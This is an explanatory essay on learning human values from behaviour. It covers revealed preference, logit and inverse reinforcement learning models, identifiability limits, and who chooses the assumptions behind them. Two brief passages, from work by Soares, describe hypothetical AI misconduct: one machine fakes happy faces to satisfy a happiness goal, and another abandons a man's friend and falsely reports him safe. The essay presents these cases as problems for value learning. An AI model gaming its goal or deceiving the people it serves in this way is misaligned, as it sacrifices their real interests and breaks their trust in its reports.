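# Learning human values from the observed behaviour of diverse participants: representativeness and consent

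## What does it mean to learn what people value by watching them?

Learning values from behaviour means recording what people do and working out, usually with a statistical model, which preferences would best explain it. Economists have treated purchases this way since the 1930s. Computer scientists took up the idea around 2000, some of them hoping to give machines goals that people would endorse. The approach is also useful apart from machines, because some people cannot tell anyone what they want, and their behaviour may be the best evidence of it.

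### Values, preferences and welfare

A value is something a person considers good or important, such as privacy or the company of family, and it guides their choices across many situations. A preference is narrower, because it is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, so "Anna prefers tea to coffee" differs both from the impersonal claim that tea is better and from the judgement that tea is good. People's preferences depend on how they rank their values, which can change. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how software might work out what its users value, gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom before safety but reverses the order during a pandemic.

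Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) sorts the theories into three families. On mental-state theories, people are well off when they are happy or feel pleasure. On preference satisfaction theories, they are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. On objective list theories, they are well off if they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they want or enjoy them. How much we can learn about welfare from behaviour depends on which theory we accept. If welfare is getting what one prefers, and choices reliably show preferences, then watching people choose is close to watching their welfare. On an objective list theory, the same observations show only what people chose. Fumagalli notes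 that philosophers and welfare economists frequently assume that choices reliably show preferences.

Few philosophers think that satisfying a preference always adds to a person's welfare. People sometimes want things because they are misinformed, and they also want things for others. A woman who gives up her evening to sit with a sick neighbour has acted on a preference, but perhaps not one about her own life going well. The usual response is to discard some preferences, or to ask what the person would prefer if calm and fully informed. But paternalism is hard to avoid if an outsider decides which preferences to discard, and nobody has an easy way to find out what someone would want if calm and fully informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be strongly linked to both welfare and choice, because people also choose out of concern for others, for justice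 and for tradition.

An invented example illustrates the difference between preferences, values and welfare. Someone observes a care-home resident at supper on 20 evenings, 10 of them noisy and 10 quiet. The resident eats alone on 8 of the noisy evenings and 3 of the quiet ones. The observer might infer that the resident prefers to eat alone when the home is noisy. A stronger inference is that the resident values calm, and a still stronger one is that eating alone on noisy evenings is good for the resident. All three inferences rest on the same 20 evenings, which support the claim about welfare much less well than the claim about preference.

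### Why watch rather than ask?

Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference, and one the person puts into words a stated preference. The distinction is not always sharp, because one can treat an answer to a question either as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind or as another piece of behaviour.

The simplest argument for learning values from behaviour is that people answer questionnaires badly. Liscio and colleagues claim that direct questions about value priorities often yield incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real-life behaviour, though they rely on earlier work for this and measure nothing themselves. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard goes further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), arguing that people cannot write down their own values accurately. He cites experiments in which men were shown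 two photographs of women's faces and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the rejected one. Many of the men happily explained why they had picked a face they had turned down.

The experiment is good evidence against the reliability of people's explanations, but weaker evidence against that of their stated preferences, since the men could readily say at the outset which face they liked. Liscio and colleagues concede that actions often leave values implicit, so they propose recording people's justifications along with their actions. But the men in the experiment justified a choice they had not made.

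The case for watching is strongest for people who cannot answer questions at all, such as infants, who have no words for what they want, and people with advanced dementia, who may have lost them. Hibbard lets parents or guardians answer for children, but the result is still a stated preference, and it is the adult's rather than the child's. Asking for justifications does not help either, because a person who cannot answer a questionnaire is unlikely to be able to explain a choice.

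But people often choose badly by their own standards. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They see no reason to doubt that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla likes chocolate better, but they do doubt that a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock prefers that investment. Workers in surveys rate their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund, so the investment may reflect a mistake about risk rather than a taste for it. Records of the investments alone would not have shown what the workers believed.

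Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to people's interests: when people passively accept a default, when the decision is complex, when they have little experience of it, when somebody is marketing to them, and when the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. They illustrate the last with a small model in which a person gives anything that isn't immediate half its weight. Suppose she can make an investment that takes 4 units of effort and returns 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, she halves both the benefit and the effort, so the investment is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she plans to make it. On the day, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the investment is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and she backs out. Her behaviour reveals two opposite preferences and doesn't show which one deserves respect. Beshears and colleagues still want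 to use behaviour, but together with explicit assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

Some preferences also cannot be learned by watching people, however much they are observed. For example, people prefer winning some lottery prizes to winning others, but they never get to choose which one they win.

### From shoppers to machines

Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that they prefer one thing to another because it gives them more pleasure. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice, leaving out mental states altogether. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices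 had left her better off. If she could still afford her old basket of goods at the new prices but buys a different one, she has shown that she prefers the new basket, provided her tastes haven't changed.

The proposal was influential, but most economists did not follow Samuelson in leaving mental states out of the theory. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, a reply to three critics, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024) still calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". The dispute is over whether preferences are mental states that help to cause choices or only summaries of patterns in those choices. Those who favour mental states point out that a student's choice of university course depends on what the student believes it will lead to, as well as on what the student wants. Two students with the same wants and different beliefs will choose differently. This matters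 for anyone trying to infer values from behaviour, because a summary of someone's choices leaves open what that person considers important.

In computer science, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a person's reward function from observed sequences of actions. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. A year later Hibbard suggested that machines should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and should repeat whatever produced it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, explains that a powerful machine with that goal would do best by making great numbers of easily made animated figures that mimic happy people. Smiles would then stop being good evidence of happiness,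 because the machine would have a reason to fake them. Hibbard has accepted the criticism.

Hibbard later proposed learning values statistically, as in machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had overtaken programs built on linguists' rules. In his design, one system observes people without acting and builds a model of them. A second system, which does act, has each modelled person rate every possible future between 0 and 1, and averages the ratings. The ratings come from models of people as they are now, so that the system gains nothing by changing people to make them easier to please. The design learns about people by observation, but it gets their values by asking simulated people for ratings. The comparison with translation is also imperfect, because a bilingual reader can check a translation but nobody has a set of correct values to check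 the results against.

Soares adds the difficulty that people may express a preference without knowing what has actually happened. Suppose a man's friend must go into hiding, and a machine acts on the man's behalf. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, use the saved resources to make the man's life more pleasant, and report that the friend is safe. If the man trusts the report, he may well prefer the second option, judging by what he sees. Most people would be appalled if they knew the truth. So a method that learns only from how people respond to what they see may produce outcomes that look good to them but sacrifice what they care about.

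### The stages of the work

Learning values this way involves choosing the participants whose behaviour will supply the evidence, obtaining their agreement, recording what they do, inferring what they want, and combining the results. A mistake at any stage carries through to the end. For example, if the observer in the care home records only who sits where, and not that staff bring trays to the rooms on noisy evenings, later analysis cannot recover that fact.

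Liscio and colleagues divide inferring and combining values into identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification means finding which values are relevant in a given setting. For suppers in a care home, these might be calm, company and a say over one's own routine. Ethicists and psychologists have drawn up lists of human values, but Liscio and colleagues find these too generic for practical use and object that experts compiled them without involving the people concerned.

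Estimation means working out how each person ranks the identified values. Researchers have traditionally used surveys for this. They can instead use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the ranking from people's actions, but critics have objected that this method cannot simultaneously establish what a person wants and how rationally that person acts.

Aggregation combines many individual rankings into one for the group, and the result depends on which rule is used, which is an ethical choice. A utilitarian rule keeps the group ranking as close as possible to the majority's, while an egalitarian rule minimises its distance from the person who disagrees with it most. The egalitarian rule protects minorities, but a single false report can shift its result considerably.

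Separating identification, estimation and aggregation helps in tracing errors. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about pandemic rules and whose inferred values differ greatly from the public's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, which is an identification error, or the software may have misread her behaviour, which is an estimation error. If Amber denies that she differs from the public, the aggregation needs checking. She may also simply be unusual. They want her to discuss the result with a software agent and with other citizens before anyone acts on it, but this safeguard requires a participant who is able to have that discussion.

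Their scheme begins with behavioural data that has already been collected. They say that people must consent to the inference and have a way to dispute its results, but the choice of participants and the terms of their agreement are settled before the scheme begins. The question of standing, or whose values count in the final result, is also settled beforehand. In Hibbard's design, the designers may simply list the people whose ratings are averaged. Soares asks whether children, animals or people not yet born belong on such a list, and leaves the matter to philosophers.

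### Why the participants should differ

Nearly everyone gives some weight to safety and some to freedom, but, as Liscio and colleagues stress, how people rank the two varies with culture and situation. Observing one group can therefore help us understand another, but it can also mislead us. For example, an observer who had studied only sociable residents might mistake eating supper alone for a sign of low mood, when the resident just likes to eat in peace.

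If half a population puts freedom well ahead of safety and the other half does the reverse, pooling everyone's data may produce a ranking halfway between the two that describes nobody. Liscio and colleagues recommend looking for several consensuses where people fall into clusters, but researchers can find a cluster only if some of its members took part.

Participants should also differ in their circumstances, because people with the same values behave differently in different situations. Beshears and colleagues report on four American companies that changed how new staff joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. An observer who saw only one of these arrangements would have concluded either that most new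 employees did not much care to save for old age or that nearly all of them did, depending on which arrangement it was.

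## How are preferences computed from behaviour?

The simplest method only checks whether a person's choices fit some fixed ranking of the options. Other methods estimate how strongly the person prefers one option to another, and some also account for people considering later consequences when they act. Inferring more from behaviour requires more assumptions about how people choose.

### Checking choices for consistency

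Samuelson's 1938 proposal included a test that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B should not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. If she does, the two purchases are inconsistent.

Suppose a care-home resident has £12 a week to spend in the home's shop. In the first week magazines cost £2 and chocolate bars £1, and she buys five magazines and two bars. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two magazines and five bars. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £9 and kept £3. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases. Perhaps her tastes changed, or the extra chocolate was for a visitor, but comparing the baskets cannot show which.

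In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer chains of choices, such as picking A over B, B over C and then C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no such contradictions, one can always construct a numerical scale of preference that fits it. Passing can be weak evidence of consistent preferences, though. If the resident's allowance doubles in the second week while prices stay the same, and she spends it all, she passes whatever she buys, because she could not have afforded the second basket in the first week.

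The test is also too strict for most everyday behaviour. In the supper example, the resident had the same two options on all 10 noisy evenings, and ate alone on 8 of them and in company on the other 2. Under a fixed ranking, she either contradicted herself or did not care where she ate, but choosing to eat alone that often probably means she did care.

### Letting choices vary: the logit model

Random utility models split the appeal of each option into a stable part, which depends on the recorded circumstances, and a part that varies unpredictably from one occasion to the next. A common version is the logit model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey published in August, trace it to work by the economist Daniel McFadden in 1973. For the resident's supper, the formula is

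P(alone) = e^(c × u(alone)) / [e^(c × u(alone)) + e^(c × u(company))]

Here u(alone) and u(company) are the stable parts, and c measures how consistently she picks the more appealing option. When c is 0, she is equally likely to pick either option, and when c is very large, she nearly always picks the one with the higher u. The formula requires the varying parts to follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive, but it greatly reduces the computation.

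Rearranging the formula gives

ln[P(alone) / P(company)] = c × [u(alone) − u(company)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of eating alone. It is positive when she is more likely to eat alone, negative when she is more likely to eat in company, and 0 when both are equally likely. On noisy evenings she ate alone 8 times and in company twice, so the log-odds are ln(8/2) = 1.39. On quiet evenings they are ln(3/7) = −0.85. Noise therefore raises the log-odds by 2.23 (calculated before rounding), which multiplies the odds of eating alone by about nine.

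These are maximum likelihood estimates, meaning the ones that make the observed record most probable. If the observer's model ignores whether each evening was noisy, it uses only the fact that the resident ate alone on 11 of 20 evenings. The log-odds are then ln(11/9) = 0.20, a slight preference for eating alone, and the record is about 14 times less probable than under the model that includes noise. The 0.20 also depends on how many evenings were noisy. With the same habits, it would be about 0.73 if 15 of the 20 evenings had been noisy, and about −0.30 if only 5 had been, in which case she would seem to prefer company.

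With only 20 suppers, the direction of noise's effect is fairly well supported, but its size is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 4.29, so noise might multiply the odds of eating alone by only 1.2 or by more than 70. The interval also assumes that each evening's choice is independent of the others. If the resident tends to sit where she sat the night before, the 20 evenings contain less information than the interval suggests. Nor does the model show that noise causes her to eat alone. If staff bring trays to the rooms on noisy evenings, the estimate of 2.23 combines the effect of the trays with that of the noise.

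### Strength and consistency

The formula contains c and u only as a product, so behaviour can reveal only the product. Suppose that on noisy evenings u is higher for eating alone than for eating in company, by 1.39 for one resident, whose c is 1, and by 2.78 for another, whose c is 0.5. Both eat alone on 80% of noisy evenings, so no number of observed suppers would show that the second resident cares twice as much but chooses half as consistently. Analysts usually set c to 1 by convention, which makes the estimates easier to report but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

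Despite this problem, we can compare how much different things matter to one person, provided that her consistency stays the same from one evening to the next. If noise shifts her log-odds by 2.2 and the presence of a particular friend shifts them by −1.1, then noise matters twice as much to her as the friend does, because c cancels out of the ratio. But we can't compare estimates between people. An estimate of 2.2 for one resident and 1.1 for another doesn't show that the first minds noise more, which is a serious obstacle to adding up preferences across a group.

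How to interpret c depends on where the variation comes from. Economists usually attribute it to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, such as a headache or a quarrel at lunch. If so, c partly measures how good the observer's notes are, and a resident whose carers record little will seem to have weaker preferences than one whose carers record a lot. Some computer scientists have instead treated the variation as error, as Rawat and Rust note in discussing Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method. Whether an unexpected choice was a mistake or had an unrecorded reason matters a great deal for working out what the person wants, but a simple logit model fits equally well either way.

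### Choices that lead to other choices

The logit model treats each supper as complete in itself, but people often do things for what comes later. Suppose the dining room has one quiet corner table, and the resident can get it only by coming down an hour early. An observer who saw only that hour might conclude that she enjoys sitting in an empty dining room.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) handles such cases with a model called a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the person can be in, such as her own room or the corner table. In each state she has a set of actions, and a table of probabilities gives the chance that each action leads to each next state. The reward for an action is usually a weighted sum of features, such as noise, company and waiting:

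r(s, a) = w₁ × f₁(s, a) + w₂ × f₂(s, a) + …

The observer records the features f and tries to infer the weights w. With c set to 1, the total value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the value of what it is likely to lead to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + d × [expected V of the next state]

V(s) = ln[sum of e^Q(s, a) over all available actions]

The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people who care less about the future. The probability of choosing an action is e^Q(s, a) divided by the sum of e^Q over all available actions. This is the logit formula with Q in place of u.

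In the corner-table example, suppose the rewards are −1 for an hour's wait in the dining room, 0 for an hour in her own room, 3 for supper at the corner table and 1 for supper at a middle table. Without discounting, the total reward is −1 + 3 = 2 for coming down early and 0 + 1 = 1 for coming down late. The model then predicts that she comes down early about 73% of the time, although she dislikes the wait.

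To find the weights, many researchers use maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and revised in 2010. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same totals of noise, company and waiting as the observed record. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random pattern that matches those totals, reasoning that anything less random would assume more than the data show. They measure randomness by entropy, which for a single choice is minus the sum of P × ln P over the options. The 2008 version measured the randomness of whole sequences of events, including the part due to luck. The inferred behaviour was therefore too risk-seeking wherever outcomes were uncertain, so the 2010 version counts only the randomness in the person's own choices.

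The calculation runs as follows.

1. Add up each feature over the observed behaviour, discounting later steps.
2. Start with a guess at the weights.
3. Work backwards from later states to earlier ones to find Q and V, and from them the probability of each action.
4. Work forwards to find the feature totals that these probabilities would produce on average.
5. Raise the weight of any feature whose observed total is higher than the predicted one, lower the weight of any feature whose observed total is lower, and return to step 3 until the totals match.

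Maximum likelihood gives the same answer. The likelihood of a set of weights is the product, over every person and every step, of the probability the model gives to the action the person took:

L(w) = product of P(a | s; w) over all recorded actions

The observed and predicted feature totals are equal when the logarithm of L is at its maximum, and the five steps stop at that point.

The 20 suppers are a simple case because nothing carries over from one evening to the next. Take two features, eating alone and eating alone on a noisy evening, whose observed totals are 11 and 8. With both weights at 0, the model predicts 10 and 5. The gaps are 1 and 3, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights rise to 0.1 and 0.3. The new predictions are 11.24 and 5.99. The first is now too high and the second is still too low, so the weight on eating alone falls while the weight on eating alone on a noisy evening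 keeps rising. They settle at −0.85 and 2.23, the same figures as in the logit model.

According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the journeys they had held back for testing. But the classic version of the method needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A road map supplies most of this for a taxi driver, but someone observing a care home resident would have to decide what counts as a state.

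### Different rewards, same behaviour

Several changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. One can double every reward and halve c, or add the same amount to every reward if all courses of action have the same number of steps. These changes are fairly harmless when the aim is to predict what one person will do.

A third kind of change is more troublesome, because it moves reward from one step to another. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

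r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + d × [expected h of the next state] − h(s)

Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that r′ leads to the same behaviour as r. In the corner-table example, if h is 3 for sitting at the corner table and 0 everywhere else, waiting has a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and the corner table has a reward of 3 − 3 = 0. Under r′, the resident enjoys sitting in an empty dining room and doesn't care about the corner table. The total for coming down early is still 2, so she still does it 73% of the time.

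The two reward functions predict the same behaviour until her circumstances change, so no one could tell from earlier records which is right. If the home removes the corner table, so that everyone eats at a middle one, the predictions differ. With the original rewards, coming down early is worth −1 + 1 = 0 and coming down late is worth 1, so the model predicts that she comes down early 27% of the time. With the altered rewards, coming down early is worth 2 + 1 = 3, and the prediction is 88%.

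More data of the same kind do not help, because the reward function has more unknowns than behaviour can determine. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. Behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to 1. Giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it always explains the behaviour perfectly, but such a reward function only restates the behaviour.

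Economists usually fill the gap with assumptions. They may assume that the reward depends on only a few features, or that the reward of one action is known in every state. In a study of people reading serial fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) set the reward for quitting to zero and measured all other rewards relative to it. Such an assumption is hard to check. Rawat and Rust warn that if it is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly while giving the wrong rewards and possibly the wrong predictions.

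Another way is to observe the same wants in different surroundings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to recover a reward function up to an added constant. They assume the amount of randomness in the person's choices is known, so the ambiguity between strength of preference and consistency of choice remains. In the care home, watching the resident before and after the corner table is removed would be much more informative than watching her for twice as long beforehand.

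The two environments may also contain different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which observing two experts who share a reward function, each in a different environment, determines that function up to a constant. Observing people in varied circumstances can therefore resolve the ambiguity if they want the same things. If they don't, a difference in behaviour may come from their circumstances or from what they want.

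A more cautious approach keeps every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person falls short of the best possible behaviour by no more than a stated amount, and discards the reward functions that would contradict this. Adding people can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it. The method again assumes one true reward function for everyone, and someone has to state in advance how far each person may fall short.

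### Economists and computer scientists

Since the 1980s, economists have estimated models of people's sequential choices, called dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust compare this work with IRL and show that, if the random part of each option's appeal follows the Gumbel distribution, the two fields use the same choice probabilities and the same equation for future value. Maximum-entropy IRL, whose inventors reached it by a different argument, is then almost the same as the model Rust published in 1987.

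Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a change that has not yet happened. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to calculate the effects of other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Computer scientists more often want a machine to perform a task well. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

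A good fit to past behaviour is weak evidence that the inferred preferences are right, because many reward functions fit equally well. Predicting behaviour under new conditions is a harder test. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model only to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This result supports the method in that setting.

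Both fields also have to assume something about what people believe, usually that people know how likely each outcome of their actions is. A resident who wrongly thinks the corner table is always taken will therefore seem not to like it. To infer beliefs from behaviour, researchers instead have to assume what people want. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and inferred how likely each player thought different serves were to succeed. That assumption is reasonable in tennis, but someone deciding where to eat supper has no equally obvious goal.

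### From rewards to named values

A large weight on eating alone might reflect a wish for privacy, a wish for calm or a dislike of the food. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to connect rewards to values that people have names for. They start from a list of values and learn a separate reward function for each. They then infer from a person's behaviour how much weight they give each value, and call the result the person's value system.

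The paper's example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city-centre route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are 2 × −1.8 − 2.0 = −5.6 for the centre and 2 × −2.1 − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway. She takes the motorway, although it is slower and efficiency matters more to her. An observer who inferred her most important value from that trip alone would get it wrong. The weights also depend on the units, as the paper acknowledges. Doubling every efficiency score would halve the weight on efficiency, so the same driver would have equal weights.

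The method learns what a value means in practice from pairs of action sequences. Each pair has a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. In real use, people would have to supply these comparisons, perhaps by rating each sequence on a scale. The method learns the weights through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had set. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger). For six agents with different weights, the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002. More than 99% of the time, it also correctly predicted which of two randomly chosen sequences an agent would prefer.

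In the other simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network (714 road segments) and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The inferred weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes, but the weights themselves were wrong for several drivers. The table shows four of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of random pairs of routes for which the method correctly predicted the driver's preference.

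| True weights | Inferred weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The second driver doesn't care about sustainability at all, yet the method gives it a weight of about 0.15. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time will often look as if she cares about fuel too. More trips on the same roads would not help, because the inferred weights already reproduce her routes. The observer would need roads on which saving time uses more fuel. The care home has the same problem if its noisy evenings are also its crowded ones. To tell whether the resident is avoiding noise or people, the observer would have to see her on evenings when a few people are loud or many are quiet.

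These results probably show the method at its best. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues inferred the weights from each agent's complete rule for choosing actions, whereas an observer of real people has only a limited record of what they did. The simulated agents also chose according to their values and used other considerations, such as personal needs, only to break ties. The researchers have tried a similar method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on real sequences of actions.

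They also assume that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, and concede that this may not be true in a multicultural society. It could also be false within a single care home, if one resident finds calm in silence and another in having the radio on.

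## Why can the same behaviour fit different values?

Every method described so far assumes something about how people turn wants into actions. The logit model, for example, assumes that the care-home resident more often picks the option she likes better. We cannot confirm this from her suppers, because the record contains only what she did. Without an assumption of this kind, the same suppers fit any set of wants.

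### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this claim. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into actions. The planner covers the person's skill as well as their habits, biases and blunders. Together the two produce a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

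p(R) = π

An observer can see at best the policy π, and must infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every R, a planner that ignores R and always produces π fits the behaviour.

Suppose the resident always eats alone on noisy evenings and in company on quiet ones. The natural explanation is that she likes both calm and company and is fairly good at getting them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate explanations that fit her behaviour just as well and would also fit any other behaviour.

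| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always does it |

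An opposite explanation fits the same behaviour as the natural one. It reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so the two reversals cancel out. Under this explanation, the resident hates calm and company but is consistently wrong about how to avoid them, so she gets them every evening.

How to help her depends on which explanation is true. On the natural explanation, the home should make the dining room quieter. On the mirror-image one, it should make the room louder, and if she wants nothing, neither change makes a difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if no reward function can be ruled out, then whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

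Even predicting her behaviour under new conditions is no test here, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour there too.

### Simplicity and further observation

Scientists who have several explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function generates the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are close to this minimum.

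The natural explanation is probably longer, because it has to include which mistakes the person makes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation of one person's behaviour would have to include how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect that person, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

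The argument has two weak points. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the natural explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a reasonable language would not do this, but concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Second, their claim that the natural explanation is longer is a conjecture, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments. The mirror image doesn't depend on that conjecture. It adds little more than two minus signs, so we cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the resident likes calm or hates it.

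Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a combination of two of them, in which the resident wants nothing in some situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the others.

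Observing someone in a second environment can resolve other kinds of ambiguity, but Cao and colleagues' theorem about this assumes that the observer knows the planner. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't resolve it.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's problem that we cannot conclude what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because the resident's liking for calm is also a fact, even if nobody can see it. An observer needs assumptions to infer what she wants from her behaviour, and more assumptions to get from her wants to what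 the home, or anyone else, should do.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game between Alice and Bob to show how one action can fit opposite values. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. She calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and have worked out that he is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If wants are facts about a person's mind, it might help to look at how Alice reaches her decision. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she was calculating odds or judging Bob's manner. Even then, we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "probability of winning" stood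 for that, and the labels in a human brain are much harder to read.

In real life, we would watch Alice in other games, perhaps one in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would be relying on many assumptions about people without noticing. These normative assumptions, as they call them, concern what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and we cannot deduce them from observation. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions.

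### What the assumptions settle, and who chooses them

The weak assumption that the resident picks the better option more often than the worse one rules out the resident who wants nothing, the one who hates everything she does, and the mirror image. It does not rule out the resident who wants exactly what she does. To exclude her, we can also assume that her wants depend on a few recorded things, such as noise and company. Few people would object to either assumption, though the second can fail if the record omits something important.

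Assumptions about particular mistakes are more controversial. Suppose that on 6 of the 10 noisy evenings, staff brought a tray to the resident's room before she had decided where to eat, and she ate alone each time. On the other 4 noisy evenings, she ate alone twice and in company twice. One observer treats accepting a tray as a choice, counts all 10 evenings, and finds that noise multiplies her odds of eating alone by about nine. Another thinks she was going along with the default and excludes those 6 evenings. Her odds of eating alone on noisy evenings are then even, and noise multiplies them by only about two.

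If the home stopped bringing trays, it would learn how she behaves without them, but not whether she had accepted them because she preferred them. A similar dispute arises when years of poor options have shaped what someone wants.

Whoever builds the model usually makes these decisions and may have an interest in the answer. If the staff decide that accepting a tray is a choice, their own routine will look like what the residents want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases and infers that they really like the products. The purchases also fit the view that the advertisements made people act against their own wants, but a company that sells the products has reason to prefer the first explanation.

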